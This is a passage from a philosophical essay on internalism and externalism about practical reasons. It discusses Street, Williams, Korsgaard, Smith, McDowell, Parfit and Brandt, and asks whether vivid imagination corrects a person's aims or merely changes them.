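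Street's rule about means seems too strict in one respect, because it covers only *necessary* means, and most things we do are not strictly necessary for anything. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of someone who judges that she ought to have lunch and can choose soup or salad. She doesn't need either one specifically, so the rule gives her a reason to have one or the other, but no reason to have the soup. Mara is in the same position if she judges that she must make peace with her brother and could do it by calling, writing or turning up at his door. The rule gives her no reason to call, though surely she has some reason to.

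Street could extend the rule to anything that would be *enough* to achieve the end. But killing yourself is enough to end your hunger, and it sounds absurd to say that this gives hungry people a reason to do it. Defenders of the wider rule reply that the reason exists but is so weak that mentioning it would be misleading. The paper argues that this reply does not suit Street, because a person may firmly judge that she has *no* reason to kill herself, and the wider rule would let a trivial judgment about lunch override that conviction. Williams avoids the difficulty by never stating a rule. He can say that a sensible person who wants lunch would consider the soup and not suicide, but he cannot say exactly why.

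Street's account allows more unknown facts to bear on a person's reasons than Williams's does, because her phrase "whatever those may be" sets no limit on how remote those facts may be. If Hippocrates judged that he had conclusive reason to cure his patients, and the forest fungus was the only cure, the passage implies that he had a reason to use it.

### Whether imagination has a place

Imagination does not appear in Street's definition or in the two rules that Greif finds in her procedure. There are two ways to interpret this.

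On one reading, what a person could learn by imagining a situation is among the non-normative facts. One such fact about Mara is that a meeting with her brother would be awkward for ten minutes and then comfortable. Street does not require people to know the facts that give them reasons, so this fact could give Mara a reason to call even if she has never imagined the meeting.

The other reading leaves out imagination. Street says a person's reasons are "ultimately a function of the reasons she takes herself to have". If picturing the meeting would make Mara value something she does not value now, that value is not part of her present standpoint. It does not follow logically from her other values, and it is not a means to anything she wants.

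The first reading is strongly plausible as far as it goes. Street places no restriction on which non-normative facts count, and how an experience would feel is as much a fact as whether a plant is poisonous. But a fact gives someone a reason only in combination with something they value. The fact that the meeting would be comfortable gives Mara a reason to seek it if, and only if, she already thinks that easy company with her family is worth having. Similarly, the fact that a plant is poisonous gives no reason to an organism that cares about neither life nor death.

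It may also be true that Mara *would* want to call if she pictured the meeting. But this is another non-normative fact about her, and on Street's account it would give her a reason to call only if she valued doing what she would want after picturing things. She may not value that, since she may not trust herself when she is feeling sentimental.

Street's procedure therefore takes account of facts about experience, but not of imagination's power to create new desires. On Williams's account, Mara has a reason to call in version B even if the wish to call would be new, whereas on Street's she has one only if something she already values makes it matter what the meeting would be like. Where imagination is concerned, then, Street recognises fewer unfelt reasons than Williams.

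### From "by her own lights" to "she has a reason"

Street says that her account relies on no substantive assumptions about what people have reason to do. Berker disputes this by setting out the Rome example in four steps:

1. If the traveller judges that she has conclusive reason to reach Rome at once, judges that flying is the only way and has both thoughts clearly in mind, then she judges that she has a reason to fly.
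2. If flying is in fact the only way, then she has a reason to fly by her own lights, whether or not she knows it.
3. The judgment that she has a reason to fly therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. So she has a reason to fly.

Berker allows that the first three steps may be true simply because of what it is to judge. He argues that the last step is different by considering judgments about somebody else. Suppose Owen Wingrave's grandfather judges that Owen has conclusive reason to become an officer, and Owen must pass an examination to become one. The grandfather's judgment that Owen has a reason to sit the examination then withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments. But it obviously does not follow that Owen *has* a reason to sit it.

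The last step therefore needs the further claim that a person's own standpoint has an authority over her reasons that other people's standpoints lack. Berker says that this claim does not follow from the concept of judging, but he does not say that it is false.

Street can answer that her definition already specifies whose standpoint counts. She made a similar reply about conflicts between a person's judgments. She gives priority to the deepest ones because the question is about *that* person's reasons, and the person is, in an important sense, to be identified with what she values most. Berker responds that inferring what reasons someone has from who she is requires another substantive assumption. He seems to be right, because a definition can stipulate whose standpoint matters, but the Wingraves would reject the definition.

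A better reply is to admit the assumption and argue for it. In a 2006 paper, Street argued that natural selection has deeply influenced human values, and that those who believe in independent truths about value cannot explain this well. They must say either that evolution pushed our values away from those truths or that it favoured ancestors who could detect them, and she thinks the second claim is bad science. If she is right, reasons depend on attitudes in some way. But as Guardo points out, her argument relies on assumptions about what people should believe given their evidence. It also doesn't show that Owen's reasons depend only on *Owen's* attitudes, which the last step requires.

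Berker's objection therefore shows that Street has assumed something substantive, but not that her theory is false. Externalists also have to assume something about where reasons come from.

The British philosopher James Lenman has a version of constructivism that is less vulnerable to this objection. In *Expressivism and Constructivism*, Lenman (2012) combines constructivism with expressivism, the view that judgments about what people should do express attitudes rather than describe a special kind of fact. On this view, someone who tells Mara that she has a reason to call is taking a stand, not reporting what her standpoint entails, and constructivism becomes an account of how people should examine and adjust such stands. An expressivist can agree with Berker that treating Mara's own values as decisive takes a substantive commitment. The drawback is that the adviser's claim can no longer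 be checked just by working out what follows from those values.

### How much room there is for error

Greif accepts that the traveller and the organisms can be wrong about their reasons, since they have the facts wrong, but he doubts that Street can also explain mistakes about values. Street gives the example of Alex, who has to weigh the pleasure of smoking against his future health. Alex means to carry out projects in his seventies that will require him to be healthy. Street says that he may be underestimating how important his health is to him.

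Greif imagines that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking indefinitely. Alex may still be underestimating the importance of his health, or he may now care less about it. If he has changed his values, he is not making a mistake. Greif thinks Street's theory gives us no way to tell which has happened, and he concludes that Street is not entitled to claim that people misjudge the importance of their own values. If that is right, other people could point out far fewer reasons to Alex, since he could escape most of them by dismissing them.

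One answer is that a difference may exist even when we cannot detect it. It can be impossible to tell whether a man has forgotten a name or never knew it, but only one of these things happened. Street's account concerns what follows from Alex's values, and is not meant to provide a method for finding out what they are.

We can often find out what a person values. Greif assumes that people are normally the authority on their own values and that their behaviour is also a guide. Behaviour is a poor guide on its own, because people often do things they think they should not. The features of valuing that Mitchell-Yellin takes from Scheffler give us more evidence. If Alex has really given up his projects, we would expect him to stop making plans for them and to hear without much distress that he will not live to finish them. If he lies awake worrying about them, he has probably not given them up.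 Some cases will fall in between, and Greif is right that in those there may be no mistake to point out. Street would also have to say more than she does about what valuing involves.

Alex already had values before he shrugged, and he could have been wrong about what followed from them. Changing his values on Tuesday would not make his judgment on Monday correct.

This answer makes another of Greif's objections more pressing. He imagines a man who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. The man had no false beliefs at the time, and nothing he then valued counted strongly enough against joining. On Street's account, he therefore had no conclusive reason to stay out. Greif objects that this would make the man's regret mistaken, although it seems entirely right.

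Williams could still call the man's conduct cruel, and it makes sense to regret cruelty. Street cannot say this as easily. Greif takes her to hold that all talk of what is right, good or wrong is ultimately talk of reasons, and on her account the man's reasons depended on his standpoint at the time. She could say that his regret expresses what he values now, but he seems to regret something about the past. We could say that he had a conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan even then only if that reason did not depend on anything he cared about at the time.

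## Views on which reasons reach beyond what a person now cares about

Philosophers have explained in two ways how the former Klansman could have had conclusive reason to stay out of the Klan, whatever he valued then. Some, mostly followers of Kant, agree with Williams that a person must be able to reach his reasons through sound deliberation, but argue that such deliberation leads everyone to some of the same aims. On this view, the young man could have reasoned his way out of the Klan if he had deliberated long enough. Others hold that he had a reason to stay out even if no reasoning of his would ever have brought him to see it.

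### Korsgaard on what reason requires

Hume and Williams both argued that if reason alone cannot move anyone to act, morality cannot rest on reason alone. Korsgaard (1986) replied in *Skepticism about practical reason* that this argument always relies on a prior doubt about what reason requires.

Christine Korsgaard distinguished two kinds of scepticism. Content scepticism is doubt about whether reason alone, apart from anyone's desires, can show that we should do anything. Motivational scepticism is doubt about whether reason could move us to act even if it could show this. She claimed that nobody can support motivational scepticism without first assuming content scepticism.

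A Kantian might propose that reason requires people never to make an exception for themselves that they would refuse to others, just as it requires them to take the means to their ends. If so, a rational person would be moved by this principle, because being moved by what reason requires is part of being rational. A man tempted to dodge his train fare would then want to pay if he deliberated soundly, whatever else he wanted, and so would meet Williams's condition for having a reason to pay. To show that the man does not meet it, Williams would have to show that reason contains no such principle, and the man's lack of any wish to pay is not evidence of that.

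People can fail to be moved by reasons they have. The essay *Reason and practical regret* gives the example of someone who wants to lose weight and knows that running would help, but has no inclination to run. Korsgaard calls such failures "true irrationality" and thinks any theory must allow for them. If indifference does not remove a person's reason to take the means to their own ends, it need not remove a moral reason either.

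Korsgaard is right that Williams's condition does not by itself restrict people's reasons to their present aims, and Williams effectively conceded this when he called Kant's view a limiting case of internalism. But this does not show that reason contains any principle that everyone must follow. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism*, a dissertation that defends Hume's side, objects that she begs the question when she interprets "rational" in Kantian terms. A Humean can agree that reasons move rational people but deny that rationality includes fairness to strangers.

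According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that people are rational only if they are consistently motivated by general principles that make up their conception of who they are. Desires still matter, but a reflective person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, argues that reason then gives the desire whatever weight it has in deliberation. But people have different conceptions of who they are. Owen's grandfather, for example, sees himself as a soldier and a Wingrave before anything else. Korsgaard therefore needs her further argument that anyone who values anything must value humanity. Without it, her account would imply that the Wingraves have one set of reasons and Owen another, much as Williams thought.

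### Smith's hope of convergence

Michael Smith tried to describe how ordinary deliberation might lead people to the same aims. As Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Smith's 1995 paper "Internal Reasons" accepts most of Williams's account of deliberation but adds that people must make their desires systematically justifiable. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes this as making desires suitably general and part of a maximally coherent and unified set.

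A woman might want to help earthquake victims in Italy but have no wish to help victims in Turkey. If she looks for a difference that matters to her and finds none, she may come to want earthquake victims to get help wherever they are. This new desire supports the old one roughly as a general law supports a particular observation, rather than serving as a means to it. It also gives her a reason to send money to Turkey.

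She could also make her desires more unified by ceasing to care about the Italians. Some desires seem no worse for being particular. A man may love his own garden and have no interest in gardens generally. Hills objects that systematic justification is not a necessary part of rational deliberation, and the gardener seems to deliberate perfectly well without it.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith made the stronger claim that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires had survived all reasoned criticism would want it. He recognised that two people could each have a well-unified set of desires, one for pleasure and the other for honour. But he thought such desires would still be arbitrary, since each person would have them only because of their particular starting point. On this view, if fully rational people would not converge on the same desires, nobody has any normative reasons,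 not even reasons that depend on their own aims.

Williams could accept that people would share reasons if deliberation made their desires converge, but he saw nothing in deliberation that would do so. Richard Joyce, who otherwise accepts much of Smith's account, likewise holds that the desires people end up with depend on those they started with. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, observes that on Smith's account everyone follows the same procedure and has all the relevant facts, so any difference in their final desires can come only from differences in what they wanted at the start.

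It would be better evidence of convergence if people who began with very different aims independently reached the same ones after hearing the same facts and arguments. A survey in which everyone gave the same moral opinions would not be enough, because people might agree only through a shared biology or upbringing. Smith himself imagines that everybody alive wants just one thing, as much pleasure in the world as possible. Their agreement would still be a contingent fact about them, and he needs every *possible* rational being to converge. So even if people with different aims did converge, we would need an explanation of why the reasoning led them there that also applied to creatures unlike ourselves. The mere possibility of a single coherent Caligula would refute the claim.

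Smith now thinks his 1994 argument fails. He had expected people to agree more as religious belief declined and critical thinking improved. To show why this is a problem, he invents two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and rejects them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. We cannot say that the one with the wrong moral conclusions reasoned badly, because convergence was supposed to establish which conclusions are right. Smith had suggested that bad reasoners show groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he could not identify either fault without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would reach.

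Smith's replacement argument starts from what agents are. He takes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing supply their own standard for a good specimen. Parasites, for example, are better or worse at living off a host. Smith thinks that an ideal agent does what he has most reason to do *robustly*, meaning he would still do it if circumstances changed. A person may fall short of this if his present desires lead him to damage his own future ability to act, or if other people get in his way. Someone guided only by the desires he happens to have can avoid both dangers only by luck. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities they need to act, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. On his view, people who lack these desires are open to criticism, and all of us have the corresponding reasons.

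This convergence is much narrower, and the argument for it has a weak point. A tapeworm with a more secure hold on its host is a better parasite, but that hardly gives anyone a reason to do anything. Caligula could likewise admit that he is a less robust agent and ask why he should care. Williams would have objected even earlier, to the claim that every agent must protect even their own future abilities. As Harrison and Craig explain in their encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons*, he thought that a person has reason to treat the distant future as being as important as the near future only if they have a particular kind of prudential psychology. Smith also postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

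Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), hopes to reach shared moral aims with fewer assumptions. According to Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, she holds that people's reasons depend only on what they already desire and on standards of procedural rationality, which concern how people should reason from their attitudes, not which aims they should have. She then adapts Kant's argument for treating humanity as an end, and her view, like Korsgaard's, depends on whether that Kantian argument works. If it does, a doctor who knows that a drug will harm her patient, and doesn't care, could still reason her way from her own desires to not prescribing it.

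### Seeing a reason without reasoning to it

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1995 that even if these attempts fail, and some people have no route to any moral aim, those people may still have moral reasons. He rejected Williams's assumption that if Owen came to believe an external reason claim, and was right to believe it, he must have got there by correct deliberation. On McDowell's view, how someone came to see a matter does not determine whether they now see it rightly.

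Children who grow up among considerate people learn, without being argued into it, to notice when a guest is embarrassed and to treat this as a reason to change the subject. An adult who missed that upbringing might need something more like a conversion, which no reasoning from his existing motivations could have produced. If he then correctly sees the guest's embarrassment as a reason to change the subject, it is natural to say that he had been missing that reason all along.

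In *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), Wang Huaping (2024) defends external reasons by arguing that conversion is a different psychological mechanism from deliberation. The argument relies on a distinction between what a whole person does and what happens in parts of their mind. On this account, a belief about reasons that comes from conversion can motivate a person on its own and let them recognise facts about value as reasons to act. Wang thinks only external reasons of this kind can explain why moral norms apply to everyone.

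An internalist will point out that conversion can lead people to opposing convictions. A cousin of Owen's might visit the regimental chapel and come out convinced of the glory of war. He would feel that he had at last seen something real, and so would the man who has learned to notice embarrassment. McDowell distinguishes them by asking what a fully virtuous person would see. As Brunero says, the argument then depends entirely on defending such a rich idea of good deliberation. The Wingraves would readily appeal to that idea too, since they already believe that something went wrong in Owen's education.

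McDowell can fairly answer that the lack of a neutral test for such reasons does not show that there are none. A performance may be good even if people with no ear for music cannot check this for themselves. But Williams also replied that sensible people take account of how they fall short of virtue. A temperate man can drink a glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding, but a recovering alcoholic had better not copy him. So even if we knew what a virtuous person would be moved to do, we would need to know more about the actual person before saying what he has reason to do.

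### Archie and the surprise party

In 1996 the American philosopher Elijah Millgram proposed a case in which a person's own failings give him a reason and also prevent him from seeing it. *Reasons and Practical Possibility* (Robertson 2019) describes the case in detail. Archie is insensitive, and his life goes worse as a result. He realises that things are not going well, but his insensitivity prevents him from seeing why. He has a reason to stay away from a funeral, because he would upset the mourners. Millgram argues that Archie cannot appreciate this reason, and that if he could, he would be sensitive enough to attend without upsetting anyone, so he would no longer have the reason.

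Archie may also be unable to appreciate what he would gain by changing. Millgram thinks new experiences, especially unexpected pleasures, can teach people what is worth doing. In an earlier paper, Millgram describes a woman called Michelle who brings a tree back to life and discovers she enjoys the challenge. If Archie became more sensitive, he might similarly find things in friendship that his current desires would not lead him to expect. For Millgram, this gives people reasons that do not depend on their existing desires and dispositions.

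An internalist could answer that Archie can learn from someone else about his reason to miss the funeral. This is better than denying that he has such a reason, which is hard to accept. Colour-blind drivers know that the top traffic light is red because people have told them, and they stop for it without seeing the colour. Similarly, a friend could tell Archie that he upsets people at funerals, and he could stay at home because he believed the friend, while remaining just as clumsy with the bereaved. This would give him an internal reason if he cares at all about not upsetting people, or about making his own life go better.

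Lillehammer considers another answer, which Smith's work suggests. We ask what an improved Archie, who has the facts and the sensitivity, would want the actual Archie to do. The improved Archie can see that the actual one should stay at home. But Lillehammer argues that internalists cannot use this answer without giving up their view, because they need some standard for what counts as improved, or sound, deliberation. If the standard depends on what a person already wants, absurd ways of thinking may count as sound. If it does not, people have reasons to deliberate in some ways and not others, whatever they want. Since deliberating is something people do, these would be external reasons for action.

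The last step is doubtful, because a standard might settle which deliberation is sound without giving Archie a reason to deliberate, just as a proof can be valid without giving anybody a reason to work through it. But Lillehammer does show that an internalist who improves Archie a great deal has to explain why the results still depend on Archie.

Mark Schroeder, himself a Humean about reasons, has a neater example of a reason that nobody could act on. Nate loves surprise parties but cannot stand them when the surprise fails. His friends are hiding in the living room to surprise him, which seems to be a reason for him to go in. But if he found out, the surprise would be spoiled and he would want to stay out.

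Brunero uses Nate's case against a principle he takes from Hille Paakkunainen, that a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if good deliberation would lead them to do it because of that fact. Defenders can say that Nate has reason to be glad if he goes in, but no reason to go. Brunero answers with Kate, who also loves surprise parties but does not mind when the surprise fails. Both walk in and enjoy themselves. It would be odd if Kate had done what she ought to do and Nate had not, merely because Nate would have disliked a spoiled surprise that never happened. Paakkunainen objects that Nate could then do what he ought to do only by accident. Brunero replies that this is common enough. For example, someone offered a drink containing an undetectable poison ought not to drink it, but only luck will stop him.

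Brunero's case is convincing, and it undermines any version of internalism on which people must be able to act on every reason they have. But it doesn't show that reasons are independent of what people care about. Nate has a reason to enter the living room because he loves surprise parties.

### What the word "reason" means

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that internalists misunderstood the word "reason". He held that we cannot explain in psychological terms what it is for a fact to count in favour of something. If we say that a man who refuses his medicine would not be moved to take it however well he deliberated, we describe his mind without saying whether anything counts in favour of his taking it.

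Robertson finds part of this charge in a 1997 paper, where Parfit seems to hold that people would link reasons to possible motivation only if they already believed that facts about reasons are just facts about motivation. Robertson answers that many internalists, including Williams, do not believe this. They are stating a condition that must hold for a claim about reasons to be true. Similarly, a railway might count a ticket as valid only if a machine has stamped it, but being valid and being stamped are still different things.

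That answer works if Williams was only stating a condition. It works less well on Finlay's reading, on which Williams thought that a reason simply *is* something that would explain a person's motivation after sound deliberation. The disagreement between Williams and Parfit is then directly about meaning, and it is hard to see how to settle it, since both were competent speakers of English. Suppose the sick man's sister says, "You have every reason to take it," although she knows he will never be moved. Parfit would say that she means exactly what she says. Williams would say that her remark adds nothing to calling him imprudent.

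Parfit also argued that if internalists are right, every chain of reasons ends in "some desire that we have no reason to have". Suppose a mother moves house to be near a good school because she wants her children to do well. An internalist seems unable to say that she has any reason to want them to do well. The philosopher Alan Goldman accepts this and sees no problem. He thinks that our deepest concerns need no reasons, and that citing reasons to love his children would be worse than odd. Brunero replies that a reason may exist even when nobody needs to mention it. A considerate husband does not think about why he should be kind to his wife, but her needs are still a reason for him to be kind.

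Schroeder's theory shows that a Humean can allow people to have reasons for all their desires. Parfit's chains of reasons also end with facts, such as that a child would suffer, which he thinks simply count in favour of acting. Such facts may be a more attractive place to stop than a bare desire, but he gives no further reason for stopping there.

### Whether internalists have a better argument

Williams described a husband who treats his wife badly and has no motivation from which he could deliberate his way to treating her better. He concluded that the husband has no reason to be nicer to her. Most people find this hard to believe, so internalists need a good argument for it. Brunero thinks few philosophers who claim to understand Williams's own argument accept it. Cohon had already objected in *Are External Reasons Impossible?* (1986) that Williams simply assumed that only something in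 a person's motivational set can explain their intentional actions. She mentions a man who makes his usual packed lunch out of habit, although he knows he will eat in a restaurant the next day.

Brunero surveys newer arguments and finds none of them sufficient. In one of them, Goldman compares action with belief. Beliefs aim at truth, and evidence is a reason for belief because it indicates truth. Goldman thinks that actions aim at satisfying the desires that prompt them, so reasons for action must indicate ways of satisfying desires. Brunero describes kicking his garage door in frustration after a failed repair. The kick satisfied the desire that prompted it, and walking away would have done the same if he had wanted to walk away. Both actions would have been equally successful, but surely he had more reason to walk away. Goldman can reply that actions aim at satisfying a person's desires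 as a whole, especially the deepest ones. But it is hard to see how kicking a door has that aim in the way that every belief aims at truth.

Markovits also argues that reasons for action should depend on existing desires in much the way that what we have reason to believe depends mostly on what we already believe, apart from what we learn through the senses. Brunero imagines a careless doctor who never looks at her patient's chart, which records a severe allergy. Nothing she believes leads to the conclusion that the drug will do harm, but she has reason to believe it will and should know better. He also compares a careful doctor who could not have known about an allergy with one who knows and does not care. We excuse only the careful doctor, so the usual motive for tying reasons to people's beliefs does not carry over to their desires. The second argument is weaker than the first because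 it concerns blame, and Williams could still call the indifferent doctor callous.

Kate Manne's argument bears more directly on what to tell Mara. Manne thinks a reason is a consideration that your ideal adviser would be apt to mention while reasoning with you. This adviser treats you as entitled to make your own decisions and doesn't press points she knows could never move you. On this view, if nothing the adviser could say about the cruel husband's wife would ever move him, he has no reason to be kind to his wife.

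Externalists will say that a claim can be true even if there is no point in making it. Manne rejects that distinction because she thinks we should explain what reasons are by looking at what people do when they reason together. Using her own approach, Brunero replies that people also reason *about* each other. For example, he and his friend Alice might list the pros and cons of their friend Bernie going to university in Los Angeles, and they would not leave out a point just because it would mean nothing to Bernie.

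This is a good reply, but the list may depend on Bernie more than Brunero allows. If Bernie hates sunshine, Alice will probably cross the weather off the pros. She may well keep "his mother will be alone" among the cons even if Bernie doesn't care, but the dispute is over whether she is then listing a reason *for Bernie*. Externalists also have to rely on such judgments, and as Lillehammer says, these will not convince anyone who doesn't share them. The failure of the arguments Brunero examines leaves internalism unproved but does not show that the cruel husband has an external reason.

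### What each view implies for Mara in version D

In version D, nothing Mara cares about leads to the call, even after she has thought it through, so Williams would say she has no reason to make it.

If reason itself favoured calling, Korsgaard and Smith would say that Mara either had not finished deliberating or was irrational in remaining unmoved. But the aims they think everyone shares are very general. Smith's ideal agents want everybody to have the abilities they need to act. If Mara's brother is too ill to manage alone and a call from her would help him, she has a reason to call, but so does anyone else whose call would help. Korsgaard could appeal to Mara's conception of herself as a sister, but in version D that conception means nothing to her. Valuing her brother's humanity rules out deceiving or exploiting him, but it may not require her to call. So even if deliberation leads everyone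 to some of the same aims, Mara may have only a weak reason to call, or none.

McDowell, Millgram and Parfit can more easily say that Mara has a reason to call her brother, because they do not require that she could reach it by deliberating from what she already cares about. McDowell would say she has one if a person of good character would see her brother's loneliness as calling for a response from her. On Millgram's view, a renewed friendship might turn out to be worth having in a way she could not have known beforehand. Parfit would count her brother's relief in favour of the call, whatever Mara felt about it.

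None of these views entails that Mara *does* have a reason to call her brother. If he used to beat her and would do so again, a virtuous person might see nothing that merited a response, and the likely consequences would count heavily against calling. So an adviser who tells Mara in version D that she has a reason to call has to defend the claim by talking about her brother and what the call would do, because nothing more about Mara's own aims could support it.

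## Whether vivid imagining corrects a person's aims or only changes them

In version B, Mara has the facts but has never pictured the meeting. Williams's verdict that she has a reason to call assumes that sound deliberation includes picturing things as well as getting the facts right. He argued for including the facts in his paper on blame, first published in 1989, and the same argument might also cover imagination.

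### Why sound deliberation includes the facts

When we work out what reasons the petrol drinker has, we ask what he would want if he knew what was in the bottle. Williams argued that we may correct the man's beliefs in this way but may not also make him prudent or kind, because every rational deliberator already wants to have the facts right and to reason correctly, whereas not everyone wants to be prudent or moral. He held that anyone who thinks rational deliberation includes morality has to argue for it.

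Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, replied that Williams had not supported his own conclusion, since he never showed that everyone wants to be correctly informed. Sobel also thinks this claim would not help Williams even if it were true. Suppose every rational person would rather look at great paintings than at cheap copies. It would not follow that people deliberate soundly only while looking at great paintings. Similarly, if everyone wants the truth, everyone may have a reason to look for it, but that does not make knowing the truth part of sound deliberation.

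Williams could answer that a wish for the truth, unlike a taste for paintings, is part of asking a question. Someone who asks which bottle contains the gin would hardly be asking if they did not want the right answer.

This version of the argument covers only part of what imagination does. A couple wondering whether they would like living on a remote island want an answer that fits the island, so they should want an accurate picture of it, but they need not want a forceful one. A vivid picture is both concrete and forceful, and a person can have good reason to want the concrete detail without the force. A surgeon wants to know exactly where the artery runs, but she may be wise not to picture the patient's children while she cuts, and she does not deliberate badly by leaving them out.

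Connie Rosati, an American philosopher, thinks that if I would want something in some improved state of mind, this shows that it is good for me, but only if I would care about that fact when thinking as clearly as I ordinarily can. This condition fits the surgeon's case, since she cares what she would want if she knew more anatomy but may not care what she would want if she were picturing the children. Sobel finds Rosati's proposal more plausible than Williams's argument, but he suspects that internalists should not let people's own concerns determine what counts as sound deliberation. He thought they needed a different argument for requiring correct information, and he later offered one.

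### Knowing a fact without appreciating it

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on the American philosopher Richard Brandt, gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, and still wants to start smoking because sixty is so far away. She has no false beliefs about smoking. But an aunt who has nursed a dying smoker seems to grasp something about the same fact that her niece does not.

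Hume tried to explain such differences in *Of the influence of the imagination on the passions*, another section of his *Treatise*. He held that our passions become stronger as our ideas become livelier, and that general ideas affect the imagination less than particular ones. A pleasure we know therefore moves us more than one we admit is greater but know nothing about, and one we enjoyed recently moves us more than one we have half forgotten. We may agree that something is valuable but feel almost nothing about it until an orator describes it vividly.

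Hume did not separate vividness from belief as sharply as we have, because he thought a belief just is a lively idea connected with something we are experiencing. He thought mere fictions are too weak to move us much. But he recognised that people can believe two things and picture only one of them in detail. He was also explaining what moves people, and nothing in the passage implies that a livelier passion is more reasonable.

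Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that a more accurate picture of something can improve a person's desire for it. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than this one. On his view, a desire is more truly for a thing when the person forms it with an accurate understanding of what that thing would be like. Sobel's subject is what is good for a person, but he thinks the argument extends to reasons. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who defined the desirable as what someone would desire if they had a perfect forecast of it, "emotional as well as intellectual".

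The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who bases value on desire is entitled to improve the desires first. We change a watch's battery because the right time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever my watch showed, a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Likewise, if wanting something makes it good for me, there seems to be nothing in my desires for better information to correct.

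Sobel answers that a desire can rest on a more or less accurate idea of what an option would be like, and that this is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value. Suppose we want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. We might have her clear her palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste affects the first one. We can see why these steps help without having a view about which flavour she ought to like best.

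This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports accuracy, not vividness in general. It also helps that the taster is actually eating the ice cream, whereas someone who imagines a marriage has only a forecast, which can be wrong even if it is detailed.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt made vividness part of a test of desires. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times, without appealing to values. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", though it does not require a therapist. A desire is rational if it would survive the process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would fade.

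The test suits desires and aversions that someone acquired by accident. Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he has avoided all dogs ever since. Whenever he meets a calm old spaniel, he reminds himself in detail how rarely such dogs bite. If his aversion gradually fades, it probably came from one unrepresentative dog rather than from anything he knew about dogs in general.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with rational deliberation, and that his test therefore distinguishes healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational ones from irrational ones. This objection is persuasive because the test relies on repetition. Going over a proof again may help me understand it, but it doesn't give me more evidence for the conclusion. If a woman pictures her chess club every evening for a year and gets sick of it, she may have learned something about chess,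 or she may only have worn out her enthusiasm.

Any desire that is stubborn enough also passes the test. If no amount of reflection would remove the man's fear of dogs, the fear counts as rational. Brandt accepted this because he thought facts and logic could then do no more. But the fear may have survived only because it does not respond to facts and logic. So a desire's survival is some evidence in its favour, but we also need to know why it survived.

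### When a vivid picture misleads

Hume retells a story from Greek history in which a vivid picture would probably have done harm. Themistocles told the Athenians he had a plan that would benefit them greatly but had to stay secret. They told him to explain it to Aristides, whose judgment they trusted. The plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states in a nearby harbour and so make Athens supreme at sea. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the Athenians unanimously rejected the plan.

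The French historian Charles Rollin had admired the Athenians for this, but Hume was less impressed because they knew of the advantage only in general terms, so it hardly tempted them. He thought they would have been much less likely to agree on justice if they had known all the details.

If Hume is right, more imagination would have led the Athenians to do something terrible without any false belief. But Aristides had also described the injustice only in general terms. The Athenians had pictured neither the tribute pouring in nor the sailors drowning. A speech that described only the tribute would have changed their minds by making one side more vivid than the other. We can't be sure what they would have chosen if someone had described both.

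Neil Sinhababu (2013) argues in *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect* that uneven vividness also distorts moral judgment. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm intentionally is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Many people think, for example, that a pilot who bombs civilians to spread terror acts worse than one who bombs a factory knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. Sinhababu thinks we accept the doctrine because we imagine intended harms more vividly, which makes our aversion to them more violent. Defenders could reply that we picture the terror bomber's victims more clearly because what he does to them matters more. Whoever is right, we should be suspicious of a preference that depends on having imagined only one of the options properly.

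Making both sides equally vivid may not be enough. Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vivid awareness of the facts can spoil a sound aim. A dinner guest who keeps picturing everyone's digestion may no longer want to eat in company. The picture is accurate, and he could picture the conversation just as clearly, but we would hardly conclude that he had no reason to come to dinner, and he would do better to stop thinking about digestion.

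David Velleman raised a more general difficulty in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can be represented in many ways that may move a person differently, and none of these ways is neutral. For example, someone thinking of buying a dairy farm could study its accounts, watch a film of the morning milking or read the present owner's diary. All three might be accurate, yet the film might make her want the farm while the diary put her off. Requiring the *most* vivid representation does not settle which one she should use.

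Velleman's argument is a serious problem for Brandt, who needed a single answer about whether a desire is rational, but it is less of a problem for Williams. If one accurate picture would lead the buyer to want the farm and another would lead her to refuse it, Williams can say that she has a reason to buy it and a reason not to. People often have reasons on both sides. But this makes reasons rather easy to come by, and an adviser who points out only one of the two may badly distort the buyer's view of her situation.

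An adviser can also choose a picture for its effect. Hume counted eloquence among the virtues, and Radcliffe (2023) asks whether it becomes a vice when speakers use it for inhumane ends. She suggests that such ends could spoil the pleasure of listening. But this offers little protection, because people enjoying a speech may not notice what the speaker wants from them until later.

### Too many lives to picture

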